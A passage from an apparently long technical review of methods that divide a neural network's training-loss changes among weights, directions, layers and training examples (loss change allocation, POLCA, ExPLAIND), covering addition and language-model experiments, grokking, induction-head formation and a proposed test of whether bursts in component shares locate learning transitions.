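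The correction made little difference. Curves with and without it had a cosine similarity of 0.99987, assuming that the published table has its two column labels swapped, as the accompanying text implies. In the 2019 experiments, by contrast, the first-order errors were huge. The learning rate may explain this discrepancy. It was 0.00001 with AdamW, so a typical weight moved by at most about 0.0002 in 20 steps.

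#### From shares to clusters

The remaining steps turn the shares into groups of examples:

1. Add up each example's shares along a direction from the start of training. Kangaslahti and colleagues call this running total the projected loss.
2. Discard every direction along which the average projected loss rises between the first checkpoint and the last. This removes directions in which the network mostly oscillates.
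3. For each remaining direction, discard the examples whose projected loss rises.
4. Group the remaining curves by shape and timing with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves isolated curves unassigned. The program does this separately for each direction, so the same example can belong to several groups.

The resulting curves no longer account for the whole loss change, because the main experiment uses only 50 of the 9.5 million perpendicular directions in the network's weight space and the filters remove all the positive totals.

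#### Dating a breakthrough

Kangaslahti and colleagues call a sudden improvement a breakthrough. To date it, they use a measure from Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, which finds the step where a curve $f$ accelerates most:

$$\text{break}(f,\delta) = \arg\max_t\; \big[f(t+\delta) - f(t)\big] - \big[f(t) - f(t-\delta)\big]$$

The first bracket is the change over the next $\delta$ steps and the second is the change over the previous $\delta$ steps. A breakthrough is "hidden" if the average date in a cluster is later than a threshold $\tau$, after which the ordinary loss curve is flat.

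Chen and colleagues applied the measure mainly to scores that rise during training, where it marks the start of the improvement, but on a falling loss it marks the end. For example, a projected loss might stay level until step 900, fall steadily by 0.8 until step 1,100 and then stay level. With $\delta = 100$, the measure is −0.4 at step 900, zero at step 1,000 and +0.4 at step 1,100, so the breakthrough is dated to step 1,100. With a threshold of 1,000 steps, this breakthrough counts as hidden, although half of the fall came before the threshold.

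The measure also assigns a breakthrough step to every curve, even a smooth one, because some step always has the largest value. A count of hidden breakthroughs therefore shows how many clusters have their sharpest upward bend late in training, but not that the changes were abrupt or large.

### The addition experiment

Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer for 10,000 steps to add two three-digit numbers. They added one direction every 200 steps and computed shares for 5,000 output digits from 1,250 held-out sums. They computed these shares every 20 steps according to the main text, but every 5 steps according to the table of settings.

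Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position but not by whether they required a carry. To measure this, Kangaslahti and colleagues calculated each cluster's homogeneity, the fraction of its digits that involve a carry. They considered only clusters whose carries were mostly in the tens or hundreds place, because a carry into the thousands place is the same as writing a 1 there. Recall is the fraction of all assigned carries that the cluster contains. They counted hidden breakthroughs with a threshold of 1,000 steps.

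| What the curves measure | Highest carry homogeneity | Recall of that cluster | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0% |
| Change in loss | 0.524 | 0.958 | 0% |
| Shares of single weights (LCA) | 0.792 | 0.772 | 1.9% |
| Squared slopes along POLCA's directions | 0.664 | 0.947 | 28.4% |
| POLCA without the curvature term | 0.948 | 0.767 | 30.7% |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.736 | 35.5% |

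If the digits are random, 45 percent of the sums carry into the tens place and 49.5 percent into the hundreds place, so the homogeneity of 0.514 for the loss is barely better than chance. POLCA's best cluster consists almost entirely of carries, even though POLCA had no information about carrying. This is good evidence that the timing of loss changes along particular directions contains information that the loss curve lacks.

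#### How strong the comparison is

The comparison with ordinary loss change allocation is weaker than it looks in the table. Kangaslahti and colleagues used only the 50 weights that were largest at the end of training, out of about 9.5 million. Most users of the method add up shares over a layer or a head, which might have separated the carries better. The results show that 50 selected directions are more informative than 50 selected weights.

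POLCA also produces a set of clusters for every direction, while the loss produces only one set because each example has a single loss curve. The highest homogeneity among dozens of sets would tend to exceed that of a single set even if POLCA's sets were no better on average. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the clustering settings and the type of directions that worked best on this task, and the tables don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

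They also tested whether the directions have to come from the Hessian:

| Directions | Highest carry homogeneity | Recall of that cluster | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.902 | 0.655 | 3.1% |
| Hessian, with checkpoints in random order | 0.856 | 0.699 | 30.4% |
| Hessian, with checkpoints in training order | 0.973 | 0.736 | 35.5% |

Random directions separated the carries nearly as well as POLCA's directions did, and better than single weights did, so high homogeneity is not evidence that a direction corresponds to the skill of carrying. Homogeneity may be high only because examples with similar gradients have similar slopes along almost any direction.

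The late breakthroughs, however, were about ten times as common with Hessian directions as with random ones. But they were nearly as common when the curves showed squared slopes, which can't be negative and don't measure whether the loss rose or fell. Kangaslahti and colleagues likewise suspect that the choice of directions explains most of the result. The count is therefore weak evidence that the loss itself fell suddenly along these directions.

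The filters keep only curves with a negative total loss change, so every remaining curve looks like learning. On average they removed 2,361 of the 5,000 digits for each direction, so nearly half of the digits had a positive total even along directions that lowered the average loss. Some of these digits may belong to a group with opposite loss changes, like the images with blue sky. Clustering the discarded curves too would show whether they do.

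#### Are steep directions the right ones?

Gradients can be large along the steepest directions even when little learning happens there. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), restricting SGD's updates to those directions stopped the training loss from falling further, while removing them from the updates left the loss curve much the same as in ordinary training. This could happen if the network swings back and forth across steep valleys in the loss while making lasting progress along their floors.

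POLCA partly avoids this problem. Each new direction must be perpendicular to the earlier ones, so later directions are often not among the steepest. The filter also discards directions along which the loss rises overall. But the 50 directions can still miss slow progress along a flat direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues consider the best choice of directions an open question. They suggest that directions chosen for long-term movement, or ones that are not perpendicular, might separate concepts more cleanly.

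They also expect the method to show where in the network a breakthrough happens, though their experiments do not test this. A direction has an entry for every parameter, so one could split its share among layers or heads by calculating each layer's or head's part of the two dot products. For example, if the squared entries for one head added up to 0.8, the direction would lie mostly in that head.

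At four bytes per number, storing 50 directions takes 1.9 GB for this transformer and would take 340 GB for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Calculating the Hessian directions also takes a lot of compute, and Kangaslahti and colleagues expect that larger models would require using fewer checkpoints and choosing directions that are easier to compute.

### English text

Kangaslahti and colleagues also applied POLCA to a three-layer language model with 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia for 14,000 steps. They calculated 30 directions and discarded 4 because the average projected loss rose along them. For 22 of the other 26, at least one cluster had a simple grammatical description, meaning one or two parts of speech covered at least 70 percent of the tokens at some position in the text.

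One cluster consisted of the words "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. Along another direction, the curve for noun phrases that rename a preceding noun mirrored the curve for similar phrases with a different role, such as items in a list. Clustering the ordinary loss revealed only the simple skill of continuing a noun that spans several tokens, and it revealed no breakthroughs except very early in training.

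There is no correct answer to compare these clusters with. Kangaslahti and colleagues refined the descriptions by reading the ten examples nearest the center of each cluster, and they did not report how often a random set of tokens would also have a simple description. The experiment shows that POLCA can produce interpretable groups in natural text but gives no error rate.

### Dividing by example and layer

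Minniti and colleagues use a different combination of units. They trained a three-layer transformer to write numbers in words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six", and calculated how much each layer helped each predicted word between checkpoints:

$$C_\ell(e) \approx S\; G_\ell(e)\cdot G_\ell(X)$$

Here $e$ is the predicted word, $\ell$ is the layer, and $S$ is the sum of the learning rates over the interval. $G_\ell(e)$ is the gradient of the word's loss with respect to the layer's parameters, and $G_\ell(X)$ is the same gradient for the loss on the training set $X$. A positive value means that the layer's change lowered the word's loss, whereas a share would be negative in that case. The formula uses the training gradient in place of the recorded movement, so apart from the sign, it equals the first-order share only for plain gradient descent on the full training set, and only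 if the gradients barely change during the interval.

Minniti and colleagues then approximate these values by a sum of groups. Each group has a list of predictions and one curve for its contribution over time. A prediction can belong to several groups in the same layer, whereas POLCA assigns it to at most one cluster per direction. Of the 13 groups in the analysis they selected, three gained almost all of their contribution before the second checkpoint, and the others did so in separate periods between about 250 and 1,500 steps.

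The groups' curves can't be negative, so this method also describes only helping. Minniti and colleagues caution that a sharp change in the loss on a task does not show whether the network learned one new computation or learned several partly or at the same time. The same caution applies to a sharp change in a cluster's projected loss.

### Tracing each movement to training examples

ExPLAIND instead identifies which training data moved the parameters. Under AdamW, every update is a sum of gradients from the current and earlier mini-batches, plus the shrinking from weight decay. Each gradient is a weighted sum over the examples in its batch, so each parameter's movement splits exactly into contributions from single examples and from weight decay.

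Let $\bar g_t(x)$ be the gradient of the network's output $f$ on an input $x$, averaged along the straight line of step $t$. Eichin and colleagues prove that the final output is

$$f_{\theta_T}(x) = f_{\theta_0}(x) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sum_k \bar g_t(x)\cdot u_t(x_k) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \bar g_t(x)\cdot \eta_t\zeta\,\theta_t$$

In words, the trained network's output equals the untrained network's output, minus the contribution of every training example $x_k$ at every step, minus the contribution of weight decay at every step. The vector $u_t(x_k)$ is the part of the update that comes from one example:

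$$u_t(x_k) = \eta_t \sum_{i=0}^{t} \frac{(1-\beta_1)\,\beta_1^{\,t-i}}{1-\beta_1^{\,t+1}} \cdot \frac{w_{i,k}\,\nabla L(x_k;\theta_i)}{\sqrt{\hat\nu_{t+1}}+\epsilon}$$

The number $w_{i,k}$ is the example's weight in mini-batch $i$, or zero if the batch doesn't contain the example. The first fraction describes how momentum spreads a gradient over later steps. At $\beta_1 = 0.9$, after the first steps of training, 10 percent of a gradient's total weight falls on the step that computes it and 90 percent on later steps. The second fraction contains Adam's rescaling.

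Replacing the output with a loss gives the change in that loss. Adding up the contributions to one parameter's movement then gives exactly that parameter's share of the loss change, as defined earlier, because both methods average the slope along the same straight line. ExPLAIND also gives information about why the parameter moved.

This can reveal activity that a share hides. Suppose that a parameter has an average slope of 2 during a step and moves for three reasons:

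| Cause | Movement | Contribution to the loss change |
|---|---|---|
| Current mini-batch | −0.0003 | −0.0006 |
| Earlier mini-batches, through momentum | +0.0005 | +0.0010 |
| Weight decay | −0.0002 | −0.0004 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

The parameter's share is zero, although the current mini-batch and weight decay both lowered the loss and the stored gradients raised it.

Each contribution is indexed by training step, parameter, training example and output. A researcher can add up the contributions over any of these, for example to find how much one class of images influenced a prediction through a single layer. Storing them all is impractical because even for the small transformer that Eichin and colleagues trained on modular addition, a single test input would have roughly 86 trillion contributions. If only totals for groups of examples matter, the program can add up the gradients within each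 group first.

The theorem does not divide Adam's rescaling among training examples. An example with an unusually large gradient increases the running average of squared gradients, which shrinks later updates from all the others, but ExPLAIND does not count this as part of that example's influence. The separation is also coarser when it is computed from saved checkpoints, because a checkpoint contains only the sum of past gradients. Eichin and colleagues could therefore measure momentum's total effect in EuroLLM but could not trace it to individual examples.

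#### Accuracy

Eichin and colleagues reconstructed the outputs of three trained networks, estimating the average gradient from 10 or 100 points along each step. They then checked how often the reconstruction predicted the same class as the network.

| Network and task | Training steps | Agreement, 10 points | Agreement, 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, digits | 20 | 99.8% | 100% |
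| ResNet-9, cats and dogs | About 470 | 99.7% | 100% |
| Transformer, addition modulo 113 | 1,939 | 74.8% | 100% |

The step counts for the first two follow from the training settings. The transformer may have needed more points partly because it trained for longer, and small errors add up over the steps. With 100 points, the reconstructed probabilities were also nearly identical to the real ones in all three cases.

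These results confirm that the contributions add up correctly, but like the sum check in loss change allocation, they do not show that each contribution is meaningful on its own. Eichin and colleagues ran two further tests to check this, one on parameters and one on training examples.

#### Pruning parameters

The first was the pruning test described earlier, in which accuracy was comparable to an established method's. The pruned network's probabilities also stayed closer to the original network's than they did with the established method, at every level of pruning, on average over five runs.

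This second result is less impressive than the first because the established method retrains the network after each round of pruning, which changes the probabilities regardless of which parameters were removed. Comparing the scores with other rankings that involve no retraining, such as removing the smallest weights once, would show more directly how much the scores contribute. The network had also trained for only 20 steps, so the test does not show that scores from a long run would work as well.

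#### Predicting the effect of removing data

The scores were less successful at predicting the network's outputs when some training data were missing. Eichin and colleagues retrained the digit network on 1,000 random subsets of its data at each of several subset sizes. They predicted each retrained network's outputs by summing the scores of the examples in its subset, then measured the correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

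ExPLAIND was compared with two established methods, TracIn, which multiplies gradients of training and test examples at several points in training, and TRAK, which works from the trained network. ExPLAIND did about as well as TracIn. TRAK did better than both, except when the subset left out only about one example in a thousand. In that case, ExPLAIND had the highest correlation. On the photographs of cats and dogs, with half of the data left out, the correlation was 0.06 for ExPLAIND and 0.05 for each of the others, so none of the three was useful.

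Eichin and colleagues call their scores statistical, not causal. Like shares, the scores describe a single training run, whereas this test measures average effects over retrained networks.

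## Whether a burst in a component's share locates a transition

A burst is a short period in which a component's share is much larger than its recent level. Locating a transition means finding both when the network's computation changed and which components carry the change. Bursts may reveal one but not the other. For example, if the shares of all the attention heads jump in the same 500 steps, the jump may date the transition correctly without showing which heads carry the change. No published study seems to have computed the shares of individual heads across a known transition, so the evidence comes from related scores and from transitions whose components researchers have identified in other ways.

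### Measuring a burst

A component's fraction of the total loss change is an unreliable measure when the total is near zero. Suppose one layer's share is −0.030 and the other layers' shares sum to +0.029. The total is −0.001, and the layer's fraction is 30. If the other shares sum to +0.031 instead, the layer's fraction is −30, although its own share is unchanged. Totals this small are common because helping and hurting shares nearly cancel.

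Subtracting works better than dividing. Let $A_c(W)$ be the sum of component $c$'s shares over a window $W$ of consecutive steps, $\Delta L(W)$ the change in the measured loss over that window, and $p_c$ the component's usual fraction of the loss change. The component's excess is

$$E_c(W) = A_c(W) - p_c\,\Delta L(W)$$

This is a proposal based on the definition of a share, not a published method. The usual fraction is still a ratio, but it is calculated over a long period in which the loss fell substantially, so its denominator is not near zero. The table gives an example with three components.

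| Component | Usual share per window | Share in this window | Multiple of usual share | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.012 | −0.055 | 4.6 | +0.005 |
| B | −0.006 | −0.020 | 3.3 | +0.010 |
| C | −0.002 | −0.025 | 12.5 | −0.015 |
| Total | −0.020 | −0.100 | 5.0 | 0 |

All three components have a burst, but only C lowered the loss by more than its usual fraction of the total. The excesses always sum to zero, because the shares sum to the total and the usual fractions sum to one. A positive excess therefore doesn't mean that a component raised the loss; A and B both lowered it, but by less than their usual fraction of a much larger total.

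The reference period is hard to choose because many transitions follow a plateau, where the loss barely changes and the fraction's denominator is again near zero. One solution is to use a period before the plateau. Another is to divide the plateau into short windows, plot the component's share against the total loss change for each window, and fit a line. The slope of the line replaces the usual fraction, and the excess is the distance from the line. However, the slope describes how the component follows short-term fluctuations in the loss, which may differ from its part in the lasting decrease.

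The window should be longer than the parameters' oscillations and shorter than the transition. In ResNet-20, gradients changed sign every 9.5 steps on average, so a ten-step window would mostly capture single swings.

Some excesses will be large by chance. To estimate how often this happens, a researcher can date the transition independently, for example with a test of the new ability, calculate the excess in that window, and repeat the calculation in windows at other times in the run. The researcher shifts the window for all components together so that their shares still sum to the total. With 96 heads, about one will pass a 1 percent test by chance, so the researcher should compare the excess with the largest excess of any head in each shifted window. A run of 20,000 steps contains only 40 separate windows of 500 steps, so a single run cannot give a p-value below 0.025. Shares also shrink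 as training goes on, so the researcher should divide each excess by the typical size of excesses at that stage.

### Grokking in modular addition

The best evidence that changes in components' scores can mark a transition comes from ExPLAIND. Eichin and colleagues applied it to a transformer that learns addition modulo 113. The network has an embedding, one attention layer with four heads, a feed-forward block of two linear layers, and an output layer called the decoder. They trained it on 4,000 sums, using all of them at every step, with weight decay strong enough to shrink a weight by 63 percent in about 250 steps on its own.

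Training accuracy was nearly perfect by about step 800, while test accuracy was still close to zero. Test accuracy then rose to 100 percent at step 1,939, where training stopped. For each step, Eichin and colleagues calculated how much each layer's movement changed the network's predictions. The influence shifted between layers in three phases:

1. While the network memorized the training sums, the decoder had the most influence.
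2. The influence of the attention and linear layers then peaked, followed by a second peak in the decoder. Eichin and colleagues see this as the beginning of the circuit that generalizes. Around steps 450 to 500, cyclic patterns that match the structure of modular addition also appeared in the scores.
3. Later, the embedding and the decoder dominated, and weight decay became more important relative to the gradients. The overall influence peaked near step 1,700.

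They then tested whether the middle layers contain the generalizing computation. They copied the attention layer and the first linear layer from the finished network into a new network with otherwise random weights, and trained it. The new network generalized within 200 steps and skipped the memorization phase. Transplanting the attention layer alone had the same effect. Using layers from an earlier checkpoint also had this effect, although the final accuracy was slightly lower.

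The experiment is valuable because the scores suggested which layers to transplant, and the transplant could have failed. It is less clear which part of the transition the peaks correspond to. If the middle layers' peaks coincided with the first cyclic patterns, they came more than 1,000 steps before test accuracy reached 100 percent. A researcher who looked only at the period when test accuracy was rising would have picked out the embedding and the decoder. When Eichin and colleagues put these outer layers from the finished network into intermediate checkpoints, predictions improved, while other combinations made them worse. They conclude that the outer layers align late in training with a computation that the middle layers learned earlier. The peaks in different layers may therefore correspond to different parts of the transition.

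The transplant is also a limited test of the scores because it shows that the finished attention layer contains something useful, but not that the layer acquired it during its peak. Transplanting the layer from just before and just after the peak would directly test when the layer acquired it.

Eichin and colleagues use scores that measure influence on the network's predictions, not shares of the loss change, and they do not call the scores causal. The layer comparison uses absolute values, so a layer that made predictions worse would look as influential as one that improved them by the same amount. For grokking, the natural choice would be to divide the change in the held-out loss, because the training loss is already low when generalization begins.

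### When every share rises at once

A sudden drop in the loss tends to raise every component's share. Lan and colleagues saw similar synchronized peaks on single steps, but these rises last longer. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) studied a transition where this problem should be severe. It did not compute shares, but it measured the network's movements and the importance of individual heads.

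In the task, each six-character string has $K$ possible answers, and a two-character selector determines which one is correct. A small transformer with four layers of four heads first learns to give each of the $K$ answers equal probability, ignoring the selector. Its loss then stays at $\ln K$, or 2.30 nats for $K = 10$, until it learns to use the selector and the loss drops almost to zero. With 1,000 strings and $K = 10$, the loss had fallen by half at step 1,850.

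On the plateau, successive movements of the weights were nearly unrelated in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.04. At the transition the similarity rose to about 0.8, which means the weights had started to move steadily in one direction. If that direction involves many weights, the shares of many components will grow together. The jump in similarity is enough to date the transition, and similarity takes much less computation to measure than the shares.

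For $K = 20$, the highest curvature also changed, from about 2.8 on the plateau to spikes that Sahasrabudhe reports as 30 to 80 at transitions. For a step of the same length in the direction of highest curvature, the curvature term in a share would be roughly 11 to 29 times as large. First-order estimates are therefore likely to be least accurate during the transition, which is when a researcher needs them. Simpson's rule, with the sum check, would correct this.

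To find out which heads mattered, Sahasrabudhe replaced each head's output with zeros before, during and after the transition. The table shows how much this raised the loss for each of the four first-layer heads.

| Phase | K | Head 3 | Other three heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| During | 10 | 1.41 nats | 1.27–1.30 nats |
| During | 20 | 1.72 nats | 1.03–1.07 nats |
| After | 10 | 3.65 nats | 3.13–3.37 nats |
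| After | 20 | 3.69 nats | 3.28–3.61 nats |

Before the transition, removing any one head raised the loss by at most about 0.02 nats. Sahasrabudhe identifies head 3 as the critical head for passing on the selector. The evidence is good at $K = 20$, where removing head 3 raised the loss by 61 percent more than removing the next most important head, but weak at $K = 10$, where the difference was only 8 percent. Most of these results come from one random seed. Sahasrabudhe also acknowledges that setting a head's output to zero gives the later layers inputs unlike any in training, so some of the increase in loss may be unrelated to the selector.

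The ablation effects cannot be shares of the loss decrease, because during the transition at $K = 10$ the four effects add up to 5.26 nats, more than twice the 2.30 nats that the network could gain by learning to use the selector. They can still rank the heads for comparison with the heads' excesses. At $K = 20$, head 3 should have a clearly larger excess than its neighbors. At $K = 10$, a burst spread evenly over the first layer would fit the ablations almost as well.

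### Components that prepare a transition

The two-factor example showed that a component can make later learning possible and still have a share of zero. Induction heads may be a real example, because each one needs information from an earlier head about the preceding token. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) tracked previous-token attention and induction behavior in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. In both models, the previous-token score jumped from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000, and induction behavior followed within the same interval.

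The previous-token head's share need not be zero here. Since the head changed before induction appeared, it was probably already useful for something else, such as predicting common token sequences. In that case, its burst would come before the induction head's and reflect a different skill.

Olsson and colleagues gave the strongest evidence that this earlier step matters. They changed the attention mechanism so that each key could include part of the preceding token's key, which removed the need for a separate previous-token head. One-layer models, which otherwise barely develop in-context learning (using earlier text to improve later predictions), then developed it, and models with more layers developed it earlier than usual. A burst in the induction head's share alone would not show this dependence.

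Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) examined the parts in more detail in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*. They trained a transformer with two attention layers on sequences of two randomly labeled images followed by a third image that needs one of the two labels. The network first guessed between the labels, for a loss of 0.69 nats, and then improved suddenly as induction heads formed. To find out what caused the delay, they supplied parts of the computation in finished form from the start of training. When they supplied the previous-token step, the sudden improvement took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. When they supplied everything except one part, the loss fell smoothly.

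They concluded that three parts interact: passing on the previous token, matching the current image to an earlier one, and copying the label to the output. Each part develops smoothly when the others are in place, and the abrupt change comes from their combination. A researcher who looks for a component that changes abruptly on its own may therefore not find one.

A simplified version of their mathematical model shows what shares would look like in this situation. Suppose that the network's output is the product of three numbers, with the loss

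$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

The slope with respect to $a$ is $-(1-abc)\,bc$. Under gradient descent with small steps, $a$'s share of the loss decrease is therefore proportional to $(bc)^2 = (abc)^2/a^2$. The same holds for $b$ and $c$, so the smallest of the three always has the largest share. At $a = 0.8$, $b = 0.4$ and $c = 0.2$, the shares are 5, 19 and 76 percent. If all three moved equally far, as they roughly would under Adam, the shares would be 14, 29 and 57 percent. The numbers that are already large have small shares, although the output depends on all three equally.

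In this model, a burst identifies the bottleneck, the part furthest behind. Researchers could test this on the image task. Singh and colleagues found that increasing the number of image classes slows matching, while increasing the number of labels slows copying. An induction head matches with its query and key matrices and copies with its value and output matrices. The query and key matrices should therefore have the larger excess when there are many classes, and the value and output matrices should when there are many labels. Real attention heads are more complicated than a product of three numbers, so the prediction could fail even if the shares are accurate.

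### Changes that the average loss hides

A burst can only reflect changes in the measured loss. If that loss is averaged over all text, a transition's improvements on some tokens may cancel out its harm on others. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after induction heads formed. Predictions improved where a sequence of tokens repeated, but got worse where a token was followed by a different one than earlier in the text. For example, the model got worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

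Measuring a more specific loss solves part of this problem. Olsson and colleagues score in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so one can divide the change in this score in the same way as a change in loss. A head with a share of −0.020 in the loss at the 500th token and −0.005 at the 50th would have a share of −0.015 in the score. The score fell from above −0.15 nats to about −0.4 nats during the transition, so the shares of all the parameters would sum to about −0.25 nats or lower. Using this score would remove much of the general improvement in prediction that happens at the same time.

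It would also help with the selector task. Sahasrabudhe measured how much the loss rises when the selectors are randomly swapped between examples. On average, this gap became detectable about halfway through the wait for the loss to fall by half. This was partly because the gap only had to exceed 0.1 nats, while the loss had to fall by 1.5 nats at $K = 20$. Even so, dividing the change in the gap among the heads might show which head starts to pass on the selector while the ordinary loss is still nearly flat.

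Some changes in a network's computation may hardly affect any loss. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, studied three language models with about a billion active parameters. In one of them, OLMo 1B, the proportion of heads that attend mainly to the first token jumped from 7 to 70 percent between two checkpoints, at 117 and 264 billion tokens. A head that attends mainly to the first token often does very little. If a head that contributed little becomes inactive, the network's computation changes but its loss might not, in which case there would be no burst in the head's share.

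### Which heads should the burst point to?

Checking whether a burst identifies the right head requires an independent answer, which is not simple to get for induction heads. In the network that Singh and colleagues studied, removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. The strongest head alone reached about 98 percent accuracy, as did the other heads together without it. Each second-layer head could also learn the task when the others were absent from the start, though more slowly. This resembles the earlier example where either of two heads was enough, so shares might show contributions that single ablations miss.

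The heads that perform induction can also change during training. Xu tested every head for induction behavior at up to ten checkpoints per model. The heads that showed it when it first appeared and those that showed it at the end of training overlapped by only about a third (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either). In the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, the two strongest early heads attended to the induction target 165 and 156 times as much as to a typical position. By the end of training, these figures had fallen to 3 and 1. Comparing a burst early in training with the induction heads of the finished model could therefore make a correct result look wrong.

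Xu's ablations show that attention patterns are also an imperfect guide. In Pythia-1B, removing the heads that later lost their induction behavior lowered accuracy on an induction test by 10.2 percentage points when the behavior first appeared, but made no real difference at the end of training. In OLMoE, removing a head that never showed induction behavior lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for randomly chosen heads in the same layer. That head attended to earlier copies of the current token, which is one step of the induction computation. Accuracy on this test was 4 to 5 percent at the end of training, so Xu compared each late result with several random controls.

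A head's effect can reverse during training. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) followed three heads in one layer. One contributed to the task early, another was prominent at step 3,000, and the third still helped at the end. By step 32,000, removing either of the first two improved performance.

Induction heads form at different positions under different random seeds. In the ordinary training runs of *What Survives the Reset* (2026), three seeds produced induction heads at 12 positions in total, with no overlap between any two runs. A head's position in one run therefore doesn't help locate heads in the next, and averaging each position's shares over seeds would obscure any burst.

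Widely spaced checkpoints make all of this harder to resolve. Xu measured how varied a head's outputs were and found that this measure rose before the head's induction behavior did. For the strongest induction head in Pythia-1B, the measure jumped from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, and induction behavior crossed the threshold between 1.1 and 6.3 billion. Xu describes this as a twelvefold lead in tokens, but given the gaps between checkpoints, the lead could be anywhere from twofold to 47-fold. The EuroLLM scores have the same limitation. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) avoided it by training a new copy of Pythia-14M and saving a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps, which is frequent enough to follow induction heads as they form.

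### A decisive test

Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence for internal early-warning signals is retrospective, because researchers find a mechanism in the finished model and then look for signs of it in earlier checkpoints. To test whether bursts locate transitions, researchers should instead use them to predict which head matters and when the transition happens, before anyone knows which head matters.

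The selector task is a good place to start because the network has only about 600,000 parameters and, at $K = 10$, the dataset has 10,000 examples. Two gradients over the full dataset take about as much computation as 156 of the mini-batch gradients used in training. Following a run of 3,000 steps would therefore take roughly as much computation as 150 ordinary runs of a very small model. The test could go as follows:

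1. Train the network with at least five random seeds. At every step, use Simpson's rule to compute each head's share of the change in the loss and in the selector gap. Save the parameters often enough to restart the run from any stage.
2. For each seed, record the window with the largest excess and the head that has it. Shifted windows show whether the excess is larger than chance would produce.
3. Return to a checkpoint just before the burst and continue training with the same sequence of mini-batches, but with the predicted head's parameters frozen. Repeat this for each of the other heads in the same layer.
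4. Measure how long each frozen head delays the transition, and compare the ranking with the prediction.

Restarting from a checkpoint is important because another seed could put the computation in a different head. Using the same mini-batches makes each continuation identical to the original run apart from the frozen head. The comparison should stay within one layer, since all four first-layer heads are likely to matter more than heads elsewhere. A random guess would then be right one time in four. Guessing would be right for all five of five seeds with a probability of about 0.001, and for at least four with a probability of 0.016.

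Even accurate shares could fail this test, because freezing the predicted head might cause only a short delay if another head can take over. The test should therefore measure how long the transition is delayed, not whether it happens. Freezing pairs of heads as well would show how much they can replace each other.

A burst could coincide with one transition for unrelated reasons, such as a change in the learning rate, so researchers need to test the timing separately. They can move the transition and check whether the burst moves with it. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the batch size, the length of the training texts and the rate at which pairs of tokens repeat all affect when induction heads form. With smaller batches, the heads form after more steps but fewer tokens.

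Changing specific training examples is more precise. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated which examples most affected induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They then retrained the models with these examples' gradients removed or with the examples repeated. Removal delayed or weakened the heads' development, and repetition made the heads form sooner, though the heads eventually reached similar strength in both cases. Removing or repeating random examples had little effect. If a head's burst in these retrained models came earlier or later by the same amount as its induction behavior, this would be good evidence that bursts show when the transition happens.

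Shares also have to do better than signals that take less computation. To date a transition, researchers could instead use the slope of the loss curve or the similarity between successive movements, which rose sharply in the selector task. To identify heads, they could use the size of each head's gradient, the distance its weights moved, or its attention pattern. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) combines attention patterns with the measure of output variety that Xu tracked. Researchers should derive every signal's prediction from the same run, before the interventions, and with the same control for chance.

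Gradient size is the most important of these alternatives to compare with shares, because it determines a head's share under plain gradient descent with small steps. If both signals picked the same heads, computing shares would add little. Shares should have an advantage where gradients are large but the weights only oscillate, or where momentum and weight decay move a head's weights opposite to the descent direction. The test should include a run with ordinary mini-batches and AdamW, because a run with plain gradient descent and tiny steps would hide the difference.
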